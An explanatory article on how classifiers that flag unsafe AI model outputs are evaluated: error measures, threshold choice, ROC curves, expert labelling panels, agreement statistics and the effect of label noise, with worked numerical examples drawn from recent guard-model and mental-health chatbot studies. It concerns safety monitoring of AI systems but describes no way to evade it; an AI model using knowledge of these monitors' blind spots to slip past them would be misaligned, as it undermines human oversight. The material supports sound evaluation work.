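# Label noise, base rates and threshold choice in evaluating classifiers for unsafe model outputs

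## What a safety classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier, which developers also call a guard model, is a model that reads text written by another AI model or sent to it by a user. It returns a score that is higher the more likely the text is to be unsafe under a written policy. The policy defines what counts as unsafe, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. To test the classifier, an evaluator runs it on items that already have a reference label, safe or unsafe, and counts how often the flags and labels disagree. Most of the counting methods come from medicine, where researchers compare the results of a blood test or an X-ray with patients' true diagnoses.

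Many current classifiers are themselves language models. To get a score from one, the developer sets it up to answer "safe" or "unsafe", then divides the probability it gives to "unsafe" by the sum of the probabilities it gives to the two words. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark that tests general-purpose language models and guard models on the same items, obtained scores for four guard models in essentially this way. Scores are called calibrated if they work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are unsafe. Scores computed this way need not be calibrated, and Hu found all six general-purpose models in the main comparison overconfident.

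### What follows a flag

When a classifier flags a response, the surrounding application determines what happens next. It can block the response and show the user a refusal, send the response to a person or to a slower and better classifier, or let it through and log it for later study. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open guard model from the company Astroware AI, lists similar actions for user requests. The monitoring described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's use inside the company and pages staff, who can stop a workload.

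The harm done by a false alarm depends heavily on which of these actions follows. A wrongly blocked response deprives a user of an answer, a wrongly routed one takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a wrongly logged one does almost no harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage defence against attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. A classifier that needs little compute screens all the traffic, and a more accurate one that needs more compute examines only what the first has flagged. Because a first-stage flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first stage can flag a larger share of traffic than would be tolerable if it acted alone. The complete system refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

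### Scoring the prompt and scoring the response

A classifier can score the prompt, the response, or both together. A prompt can be scored before the model writes anything, so blocking it at that point saves the computation needed to generate an answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers only prompts, while other open guard models, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, also handle responses. But a prompt score doesn't show whether the output is unsafe, because the model may refuse a dangerous request.

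A prompt's label can be a poor guide to whether the response is harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. They used a language model to label the 41,944 resulting prompt-response pairs, after checking its labels against two human annotators on 1,050 of them. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 3.66% of the responses were labelled harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, barely better than chance. The disagreement is probably smaller for requests that are harmful in the ordinary sense, because roughly five in six of the "malicious" prompts came from datasets where the label means prompt injection (an attempt to override the model's instructions), which need not involve asking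 for anything harmful. A second result doesn't depend much on how "malicious" is defined. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, so a label on the prompt alone can't predict which models will respond harmfully.

Classifiers show the same limit. Mishra and colleagues trained five of them on prompts with responses, then tested each with and without the response in view. For four of the five, between 46% and 49% of flags were correct when the classifier saw only the prompt, and between 58% and 64% when it saw the response as well. (A classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better in the first condition; they did not train one.)

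A classifier that reads only the response can misjudge it, because the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore judge each response in its full conversational context, to fix weaknesses in an earlier generation that examined outputs in isolation. But context can also mislead a classifier. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, paired safe and harmful prompts with safe and harmful responses. Including a harmful prompt made the best classifier more likely to flag the response, whether or not the response was harmful. That classifier was also notably weak at detecting harmful responses to innocent-looking prompts. A test set that paired harmful prompts only with harmful responses and safe prompts only with safe responses would hide both faults, because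 a classifier could pass by judging the prompt alone.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an evaluator has a test set of 2,000 model responses, 1,000 labelled unsafe and 1,000 labelled safe. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 900 of the unsafe responses and 10 of the safe ones. The operator intends to run it on 1,000,000 responses a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. Each test response falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether the classifier flags it.

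| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false positives, FP) | 910 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives, FN) | 990 (true negatives, TN) | 1,090 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

"Positive" here means flagged, as a medical test is positive when it indicates disease. A false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss. The usual error measures are all ratios computed from the counts of these errors and of correct decisions. Several have two or three names because researchers in medicine and computer science named them separately.

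| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall, true-positive rate) | share of unsafe items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False-negative rate (miss rate) | share of unsafe items that it lets through | FN / (TP + FN) | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Specificity | share of safe items that it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 990 / 1,000 = 99% |
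| False-positive rate (false-alarm rate) | share of safe items that it flags | FP / (TN + FP) | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | share of flagged items that are unsafe | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 910 = 98.9% |
| Negative predictive value | share of unflagged items that are safe | TN / (TN + FN) | 990 / 1,090 = 90.8% |

Sensitivity and specificity each use counts from a single column of the two-by-two table. If the evaluator doubled the number of safe responses in the test set by drawing more from the same source, the false positives and true negatives would both roughly double, and specificity would stay about the same. Each predictive value uses counts from a row, which includes both columns, so it changes whenever the proportion of unsafe items changes.

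Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 1*, illustrate the distinction with a liver scan. The scan was abnormal in 231 of 258 patients with diseased livers, a sensitivity of 90%, and normal in 54 of 86 patients without disease, a specificity of 63%. A doctor with a scan result doesn't know whether the patient has the disease, and needs to know what proportion of patients with abnormal scans do. Similarly, a reviewer looking at a flagged response needs to know what proportion of flagged responses are unsafe. Bland's course notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease* (2008), treat predictive values as properties of a test in a particular population. The 98.9% in the example applies to a test set that is half unsafe, and the figure will be far lower on traffic where 1 in 1,000 responses is unsafe.

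Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, which is (900 + 990) / 2,000 = 94.5% in the example. It is a poor summary when one class is rare. Bland gives the case of a test that always comes back negative. If 5 people in 100 have the disease, the test is right 95% of the time but detects no cases. On the operator's traffic, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Papers on guard models often also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 94.2% here. F1 leaves out the true negatives but, like precision, depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items.

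Accuracy does not show which kind of error a classifier makes, even on a balanced test set. Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, so that a model could not score well by flagging everything. Two of the general-purpose models had similar accuracy, 82.7% for Gemma-2-9B and 84.7% for gpt-4.1-mini. But Gemma flagged 27% of the benign items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged about 6% of the benign items and missed about 25% of the harmful ones. An operator who blocks flagged items automatically would have good reason to choose a different model from one who sends them to a review team.

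A miss in such a table may also reflect a difference in policy. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, missed about half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, but its own policy covers only four types of harm, and many of the items fell outside them. Those misses still count as errors for an operator who needs the other harms caught, but they don't show that ShieldGemma is bad at detecting the harms Google built it to detect.

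### Moving the threshold

Each of these measures depends on the threshold as well as the classifier. To see the threshold's effect, suppose a classifier scores ten responses. The five unsafe responses score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the five safe ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Unsafe flagged | Missed | Safe flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
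| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 3 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 2 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise or stay the same. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.65 catches one more unsafe response without adding a false alarm, but every later gain comes with a false alarm. A classifier's operating point is its pair of sensitivity and false-positive rate at a given threshold, on given data.

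*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 items, 54.7% of them unsafe. One model, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", which amounts to a score with three levels. The evaluator must therefore set a threshold by choosing whether "controversial" counts as a flag, although the paper presents this as a question of labelling. If it doesn't count, recall is 47% and precision is 89%, which imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. If it does, recall rises to 84%, the highest of the 14 models, but precision falls to 69% and the implied false-positive rate rises to about 46%.

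Harsh and colleagues prefer the second setting because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and they rank all the models by recall. The top-ranked classifier flagged 46% of the safe items. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the "safe" labels came from an automated toxicity score cut off at 0.5. But an operator whose traffic is almost all harmless would want to see that false positive rate alongside the 84% recall.

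### The ROC curve and the area under it

An evaluator can plot a classifier's operating points at every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner for a good classifier and follows the diagonal for one that scores at random.

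Bland works through a medical example, a blood enzyme that helps to distinguish a heart attack from unstable angina. With a cut-off of 100, sensitivity is 96% and specificity is 62%. Raising the cut-off to 200 lowers sensitivity only to 93% and raises specificity to 91%, a favourable trade-off that would be hard to see from either pair of numbers alone. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* points out that an ROC curve can guide such a choice only if its points are labelled with their thresholds. Without those labels, the reader cannot tell which threshold to set on the classifier.

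The area under the ROC curve, AUROC, summarizes the whole plot in one number, normally between 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, interpreted it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To calculate it, the evaluator compares every positive with every negative, gives 1 point for each pair in the right order and ½ for each tie, and takes the average. In their example, a radiologist rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans on a five-point scale. The total was 2,642 points over 2,958 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.893. The ten invented responses make 25 pairs, of which 22 are in the right order, so their AUROC is 0.88.

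As Hanley and McNeil note, the calculation uses only the order of the scores. Halving all ten invented scores leaves the AUROC at 0.88, but a threshold of 0.50 then catches none of the five unsafe responses, because the highest score is now 0.475. The AUROC measures ranking without setting a threshold, so an operator can't use it to work out how many unsafe responses the deployed system will stop.

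AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose two classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.99. One ranks 98% of the unsafe responses above every safe response and scatters the remaining 2% evenly among the safe ones. The other separates the two groups perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to 1% of the safe responses. At a threshold that produces no false alarms, the first catches 98% of unsafe responses and the second catches none. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity operates at a false-positive rate of 1%, at the left edge of the plot, and the other 99% of the plot's width doesn't affect its performance there.

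### What a reported score takes for granted

An evaluator who reports "sensitivity 90%, specificity 99%" as a forecast of how the classifier will perform in use assumes that the reference labels are right, that the mix of items in the test set resembles the traffic, and that the threshold will work on new data as it did on the data used for the report. It makes sense to examine these assumptions in this order because each later check depends on the earlier ones.

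## Producing reference labels with a panel of experts

The example classifier's 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity measure its agreement with reference labels, which people produce by reading responses and applying the policy. Judging harms such as encouraging self-harm or advising a teenager on drug doses takes specialist knowledge, so evaluators recruit panels of experts and derive one consensus label per item from their separate ratings. Several teams described such panels in detail in 2025 and 2026, mostly in mental health, where the judgements are hard and a missed danger can be fatal.

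### Writing the policy and fixing the unit

Raters who are asked only whether a response is harmful will each interpret "harmful" slightly differently, so a usable policy describes behaviour that they can find in the text. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested how consistently clinicians apply the policy behind VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The policy has five dimensions, including whether the chatbot asks directly about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk. The raters' form splits these dimensions into 30 items, each tied to a specific criterion, and the most serious fault in a dimension determines its rating. For example, a chatbot that gives no crisis resources to a user who needs them is rated "High Potential for Harm" on the dimension of guiding people to human care,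 regardless of what else it does well on that dimension.

The evaluator also has to decide whether a label applies to a single response, an exchange or a whole conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on simulated conversations with adolescents. In one of them, a 16-year-old who has nightmares about a violent aunt asks whether they have PTSD. The chatbot declines to diagnose several times, then says under repeated pressure that PTSD is likely. A rater who labels single replies would pass the early refusals, but the conversation fails under the SAFE-Teen policy because of the later reply.

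Experts should label the same unit of text that the classifier reads. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared moderation services with prompted language models on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Earlier collections labelled each user from their posting history, but moderation services score one message at a time, so Krishnan and colleagues labelled single posts. They labelled the danger to the person posting rather than the harmfulness of the text. A farewell note may show that its writer is about to attempt suicide without containing anything harmful to readers, so a classifier built to detect harmful text can look wrong when scored against these labels.

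### Choosing and training the raters

A professional licence doesn't guarantee the relevant expertise. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 50 clinicians with verified medical licences rate 112 short psychiatric case descriptions (vignettes) on a four-level scale: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 48 hours, or immediate help. Only 12 of the clinicians had a recorded specialty, and of those seven were general practitioners and one was a psychiatrist. General practitioners often decide how urgently a patient needs to be seen, so the panel may suit the task, but its labels don't represent a consensus among psychiatrists.

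Mock and colleagues recruited more selectively. Over 100 people answered an open posting that required a clinical license and experience treating adolescents. The team interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial. Five more clinicians joined through earlier collaborations.

Raters usually train by labeling some pilot items separately, comparing their answers, discussing the differences and helping to revise the policy. The SAFE-Teen policy went through 11 rounds of review, and ten of the clinicians rated 30 conversations in practice rounds of 10 and 20. Bentley and colleagues trained their six raters beforehand, then measured agreement after every 30 conversations and gave general feedback to keep their ratings from diverging.

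Krishnan and colleagues held no training because they wanted to know whether a psychiatrist who hadn't helped write the policy would understand it as intended from the text alone. Practice sessions would have moved the raters towards the author's own interpretation. Skipping training makes sense for testing a policy, but an evaluator who mainly needs consistent labels should train the raters and keep the pilot items out of the final test set, because the raters have already discussed them. SAFE-Teen also used its 30 practice conversations to choose the automated judge that scored the main experiment, so that choice relied partly on ratings made while the team was still revising the policy.

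### Collecting the ratings

At least two raters, and usually three or more, then label each item on their own. They should not see one another's answers, the name of the model that wrote the response, or the classifier's score, since any of these could sway them. The SAFE-Teen clinicians gave their own ratings before seeing the automated judge's result, then recorded separately whether they agreed with it.

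Raters can lose their blinding if they helped to prepare the material they rate. One of the six VERA-MH raters had helped to write the profiles of the simulated users and so knew how much suicide risk each was meant to show. Bentley and colleagues excluded that rater from every analysis of the users' risk and realism. They also rotated the raters so that each conversation went to one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, which spreads each rater's habits across the data.

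The clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study spent about 1.7 minutes on each vignette. Some of their disagreement may come from haste, but the study gives no way to tell how much.

### Combining the ratings

The simplest rule is to take the label that most raters chose. Suppose three raters each label 90% of items correctly and make their errors independently. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. If each rater is right on 80% of items, the majority is right on 89.6%, and if each is right on 60%, the majority is right on only 64.8%. Voting therefore cuts the error rate by 72% when raters are 90% accurate, but by only 12% when they are 60% accurate.

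The gain from a majority vote depends on the raters making independent errors. If they share all their errors, three raters are no more accurate than one. Suppose each rater still mislabels 10% of items, but half of those errors come from a sentence in the policy that all three misread in the same way, and the rest are independent. All three then mislabel the same 5% of items, and the majority is right on about 94.2%. Adding more raters with the same misreading can't raise that above 95%.

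An evaluator can also require more or fewer votes for an unsafe label. Suppose three independent raters each recognize 80% of unsafe responses and 98% of safe ones. A majority vote recognizes 89.6% of the unsafe responses and 99.9% of the safe ones. If one vote is enough to label a response unsafe, the panel recognizes 99.2% of the unsafe responses but only 94.1% of the safe ones. Under this rule, most of the "unsafe" labels would be wrong in a set with few unsafe responses.

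Voting is simple and easy to check, but it gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene published a statistical model in 1979 that estimates each rater's accuracy without using true labels. The procedure starts from provisional labels, often the majority votes. The evaluator uses these to estimate the share of items that are unsafe and how often each rater recognizes unsafe and safe items. The evaluator then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe, given how each rater voted. These probabilities replace the provisional labels, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

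For example, suppose the procedure estimates that rater A recognizes 95% of unsafe items and 98% of safe ones, while B and C each recognize 60% of unsafe items and 90% of safe ones. A calls an item unsafe, and B and C call it safe. An unsafe item would produce those votes with probability 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and a safe item with probability 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162. If half the items are unsafe, the probability that this one is unsafe is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.0162), or 90%, although the majority voted safe. If only 2% of the items are unsafe, the same votes give a probability of 16%.

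The model works best with a large pool of raters of uneven quality who each label many items. It would have suited the triage panel badly, because a four-level scale requires estimating 12 separate error rates for each clinician, and the median clinician rated only 12 vignettes. The model also assumes that raters err independently given the true label. If two of three raters misread the policy in the same way, the procedure counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives less weight to the rater who read it correctly.

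Discussion can recover information that counting votes cannot. One rater may have noticed a detail that the other two missed, and an argument over a single item often exposes an ambiguous sentence in the policy. But discussion takes time, and a panel may defer to its most senior or most confident member, so the evaluator should record the independent ratings before the discussion starts.

A majority vote is usually enough for a small trained panel, with discussion only for cases where the raters split. Bentley and colleagues used the majority rating, or the psychologist's rating when all three raters differed, which happened in one of the 450 combinations of conversation and dimension. The psychologist dissented in 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, so letting the psychologist decide every case would have changed very few labels.

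### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can look high when the raters have little in common, because two people who call nearly everything safe will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because chance agreement depends on how common each label is, kappa does too. The table shows two pairs of raters. Each pair labels 1,000 items and agrees on 98% of them.

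| | Each rater marks 50% unsafe | Each rater marks 2% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 490 | 10 |
| Only one says unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| Both say safe | 490 | 970 |
| Observed agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% |
| Kappa | 0.96 | 0.49 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness, because when one rater in the second pair calls an item unsafe, the other agrees only half the time, compared with 98% of the time in the first pair. But it also means that a kappa from a test set that is half unsafe is a poor guide to how well the same raters would agree on ordinary traffic. An evaluator should report both kappa and how often a second rater confirms an unsafe label.

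Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, who need not be the same people for every item. It compares the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item with the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from the overall proportions of the labels. In the triage study, 63.1% of pairs agreed and Fleiss' kappa was 0.502. Chance agreement was therefore about 26%, close to the 25% that four equally common labels would give.

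Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be calculated even when some ratings are missing. In VERA-MH, three of the six clinicians rated each of the 450 combinations of conversation and dimension. That gives three pairs of ratings per combination, or 1,350 pairs, of which 229 (17.0%) disagreed. Given how often the clinicians used each of the four categories, about 72% of pairs would disagree by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.170 / 0.72, or about 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

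For ordered categories, alpha and some versions of kappa can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. Krishnan and colleagues used quadratic weights, under which a one-step disagreement on a four-level scale counts one-ninth as much as one between the two ends. Each pair of their psychiatrists disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts they compared, always by one step, and the weighted kappas ranged from 0.938 to 0.957.

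High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because three raters who misunderstand the policy in the same way can reach a kappa of 1. All the VERA-MH raters worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues warn that the company's shared procedures and culture may have inflated the raters' agreement.

### How well recent panels agreed

Two more recent studies had clinicians rate chatbot responses directly. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors, using five-point scales. They report the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than between raters. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists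 and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 responses. For comparison, three annotators labeled each item in WildGuardTest, a 2024 test set for guard models, and their Fleiss' kappa on whether a response was harmful was 0.50.

| Panel | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 112 vignettes, 5 to 8 clinicians each, four levels of urgency | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
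| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations, 3 clinicians each, five dimensions | alpha 0.77 |
| Mock and colleagues | 30 conversations, 3 clinicians each, 22 criteria | alpha 0.55 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 responses, 3 psychiatrists each, eight factors | intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20 of 516 posts, 3 psychiatrists each, four levels of risk | weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 |
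| OpenAI | model responses, desirable or undesirable | 71% to 77% of ratings agree |
| WildGuardTest (2024) | responses, harmful or not, 3 annotators each | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the statistics, scales and mixtures of items differ. OpenAI's 71% to 77% is higher than the 63.1% in the triage study, but OpenAI's clinicians had only two labels to choose from. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they used both labels equally often, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if they called 80% of responses desirable. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair".

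The best figures in the table rest on the least evidence. One psychiatrist, a co-author, labelled all 516 posts in Krishnan and colleagues' corpus, and two colleagues from his department joined him in relabelling a random 20. If two raters agree on 17 of 20 posts, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. A random sample of that size would also contain only about two posts at the "Ideation" level, which the automated methods had the most trouble separating from the next level up. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the check shows only that other clinicians can follow the policy, and that the remaining 496 labels depend on one person. The same psychiatrist wrote the prompt that did best in their comparison. He wrote it before labelling anything, but a prompt that shares his reading of the policy still has an advantage when it is scored against his labels.

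In the SAFE-Teen data, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the better of the two candidate judges, matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of conversation-criterion pairs, but alpha was only 0.63. In most pairs the criterion was judged not to apply, and because this label was so common, agreement was easy. Only 58 pairs allowed a comparison of how the judge and the clinicians rated the chatbot's handling of a criterion, and on those alpha was 0.66.

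### Disagreement as error and as judgement

One can treat these disagreements as mistakes to remove. If two people apply the same policy to the same text and reach different labels, either one of them has overlooked something or the policy is ambiguous, and training or better wording should help. The VERA-MH results support this view. With concrete criteria and trained raters, all three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of ratings, and at least two agreed on all but one. The most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. A single form item can move a rating from one end to the other, so missing one sentence could cause a disagreement this large.

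Jafari and colleagues argue that experts can also disagree because they hold different and defensible views of good care. Some psychiatrists in their study were consistently stricter than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, a pattern that carelessness should not produce. Agreement was low, and on one factor it was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, the topics where a wrong label matters most. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Averaging their scores could produce a position that none of them held, and adding raters would only make that average more precise.

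Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are, though they are enough to show that the differences exist. Their task also left more room for opinion than the VERA-MH form, which covers specific things the chatbot did or failed to do. The difference between the two studies suggests that a detailed policy removes much of the disagreement, although the raters' shared employer may explain part of the difference.

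But a detailed policy removes disagreement partly by settling the contested question in advance. VERA-MH requires a chatbot to ask directly about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk. A clinician who believed that this question would sometimes drive a person away would still have to mark its absence as a fault. This is acceptable for testing a classifier, whose job is to apply the operator's policy. However, the operator has to choose between clinical approaches openly when writing the policy, rather than leave the choice to a vote among whichever three clinicians join the panel.

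Some disagreement will remain even then. Practice brought the SAFE-Teen clinicians' ratings closer together but did not end their disagreements, and alpha across the two practice rounds was 0.55. One difficulty was how to balance asking about risk early against raising worries the teenager didn't have. Mock and colleagues, following Jafari and colleagues, attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values and training. Part of it may be ambiguity, because the clinicians often disagreed about whether a criterion applied.

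### Items on which the panel splits

A majority vote conceals these disputes by giving a two-to-one item the same label as a unanimous one. Weilnhammer and colleagues kept them visible by calling a vignette "clear" if at least 75% of its raters chose the same level, and an "edge" case if all its raters, or all but one, chose from the same two neighbouring levels. Of the 112 vignettes, 62 were clear, 48 were edge cases and two were neither. The rule for clear vignettes is slightly uneven, because one with eight raters could have two dissenters, while one with five, six or seven could have only one.

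Keeping contested items as a third class lets the evaluator report how often the classifier flags them without having to choose a correct label. It also helps the operator, who may want to send such responses to a reviewer. These items need careful scoring, because accepting either label makes them easier than the clear ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues counted a chatbot's answer to an edge case as correct if it matched either of the two levels. GPT-4o got none of the six clear "within a week" vignettes right, but scored 89.5% on the edge cases between "within a week" and "within 48 hours", where choosing the more urgent level was enough. Its average over the four clear categories is 49%, and including the three edge categories raises it to 64%.

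Soft labels preserve more of the information. If two of three raters call a response unsafe, its label is 0.67, and flagging it adds 0.67 to the true positives and 0.33 to the false positives. This treats the division of opinion as part of the answer, which suits the kind of disagreement Jafari and colleagues describe. Soft labels need a fairly large panel to work well, because three raters chosen at random will be unanimous one time in four on a response that divides experts evenly.

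Dropping items the experts disagree on is the easiest choice, but it inflates the classifier's measured performance, because responses that are hard for experts tend to be hard for classifiers too. Suppose the panel that labeled the example test set split on 150 of the unsafe responses and 100 of the safe ones, but its majority labels for them are still correct.

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
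| Unsafe, panel agreed | 850 | 816 |
| Unsafe, panel split | 150 | 84 |
| Safe, panel agreed | 900 | 1 |
| Safe, panel split | 100 | 9 |

On all 2,000 responses, sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%, as before. On the 1,750 undisputed responses, sensitivity rises to 96% and the false-positive rate falls to 0.11%. The classifier hasn't changed, and it will still receive borderline responses when the operator deploys it.

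The same thing happens in published figures. The 91% agreement between the SAFE-Teen judge and the clinicians covers 612 of the 658 pairs. On the other 46, all three clinicians chose different categories, so there was no majority to match. The 91% therefore applies only to cases clear enough for at least two clinicians to agree. Counting the 46 as failures would lower the figure to about 85%, but that would be too harsh. An evaluator who drops contested items should report how many there were and the classifier's flag rate on them.

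### Panels of language models

Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have language models produce the labels, as Mishra and colleagues did. The evidence from VERA-MH is fairly encouraging. Four judge models each applied the clinicians' form to the same 90 conversations, and their agreement with the clinicians' consensus ranged from alpha 0.77 to 0.82. A consensus contains less random error than one person's rating, so these figures don't show that the judges were more reliable than the clinicians, whose alpha among themselves was 0.77. When Bentley and colleagues treated one judge, GPT-4o, as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

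The four model judges did less well on the most serious ratings. When the clinicians' consensus was "High Potential for Harm", individual models matched it 77% to 85% of the time. Labels from any one model would therefore have missed at least 15% of these cases, which matter most for a safety classifier.

Taking the majority of repeated runs of the same model adds very little to a single run. In a second experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort chatbots' free-text advice by urgency, and took the majority of three runs. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.988, but the majority labels matched those of two human coders only 81.6% of the time. The human coders matched each other about as often (82.6%), so the model was a reasonable substitute for one person.

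Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. The 15 chatbots in the triage study came from eight companies, yet 763 of their 786 errors against the prespecified levels were in the same direction, towards more urgent care. On the 28 vignettes meant to need assessment within a week, they gave 82 correct answers in 419 trials. A majority vote among all the chatbots needs at least eight correct answers on a vignette to be right, so it could have been right on at most ten of the 28.

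Those levels were questionable. GPT-5.4 had written each vignette to fit a given level, and the clinicians reached a clear consensus on 11 of the vignettes meant for "within a week" but placed 5 of them at the next level up. But the chatbots also averaged only 28.9% on the six vignettes that the clinicians clearly placed at "within a week".

Shared errors are especially misleading when the classifier under test is itself a language model. If the classifier and the models that supply the labels miss the same kind of unsafe response, the evaluator counts each miss as correct. Bentley and colleagues advise against using a single model, or model family, to evaluate itself, and suggest pooling several judges instead. Pooling removes errors peculiar to one model, but only comparison with human experts can reveal a mistake that all the models make.

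## How label errors distort measured sensitivity and specificity

Even a careful panel mislabels some responses, and an evaluator who trusts the labels then counts some of the classifier's correct decisions as errors. The evaluator can estimate how much this matters by treating the labeller, whether one expert, a panel or a language model, as a second classifier with its own sensitivity and specificity.

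### Measured rates when errors are independent

Suppose the example classifier really flags 90% of unsafe responses and 1% of safe ones. The test set has 1,000 truly unsafe and 1,000 truly safe responses, but the labeller is 95% sensitive and 95% specific. Suppose also that the classifier and the labeller err independently given the truth. The classifier is then equally likely to miss an unsafe response whether the labeller got it right or wrong, and equally likely to flag a safe response in either case.

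| True status and label | Responses | Flagged (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, labelled unsafe | 950 | 855 |
| Safe, labelled unsafe | 50 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe, labelled safe | 50 | 45 |
| Safe, labelled safe | 950 | 9.5 |

The evaluator sees only the labels. The classifier flags 855.5 of the 1,000 responses labelled unsafe, so its measured sensitivity is 85.6%. It also flags 54.5 of the 1,000 labelled safe, so its measured false-positive rate is 5.45% instead of the true 1%. Most of these apparent false alarms (45 of the 54.5) are unsafe responses that the classifier caught and the labeller missed.

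The same calculation works for any set of rates. Let p be the base rate, S and F the classifier's true sensitivity and false-positive rate, and a and b the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Then:

measured sensitivity = [p·a·S + (1 − p)(1 − b)·F] / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

measured false-positive rate = [p(1 − a)·S + (1 − p)·b·F] / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)·b]

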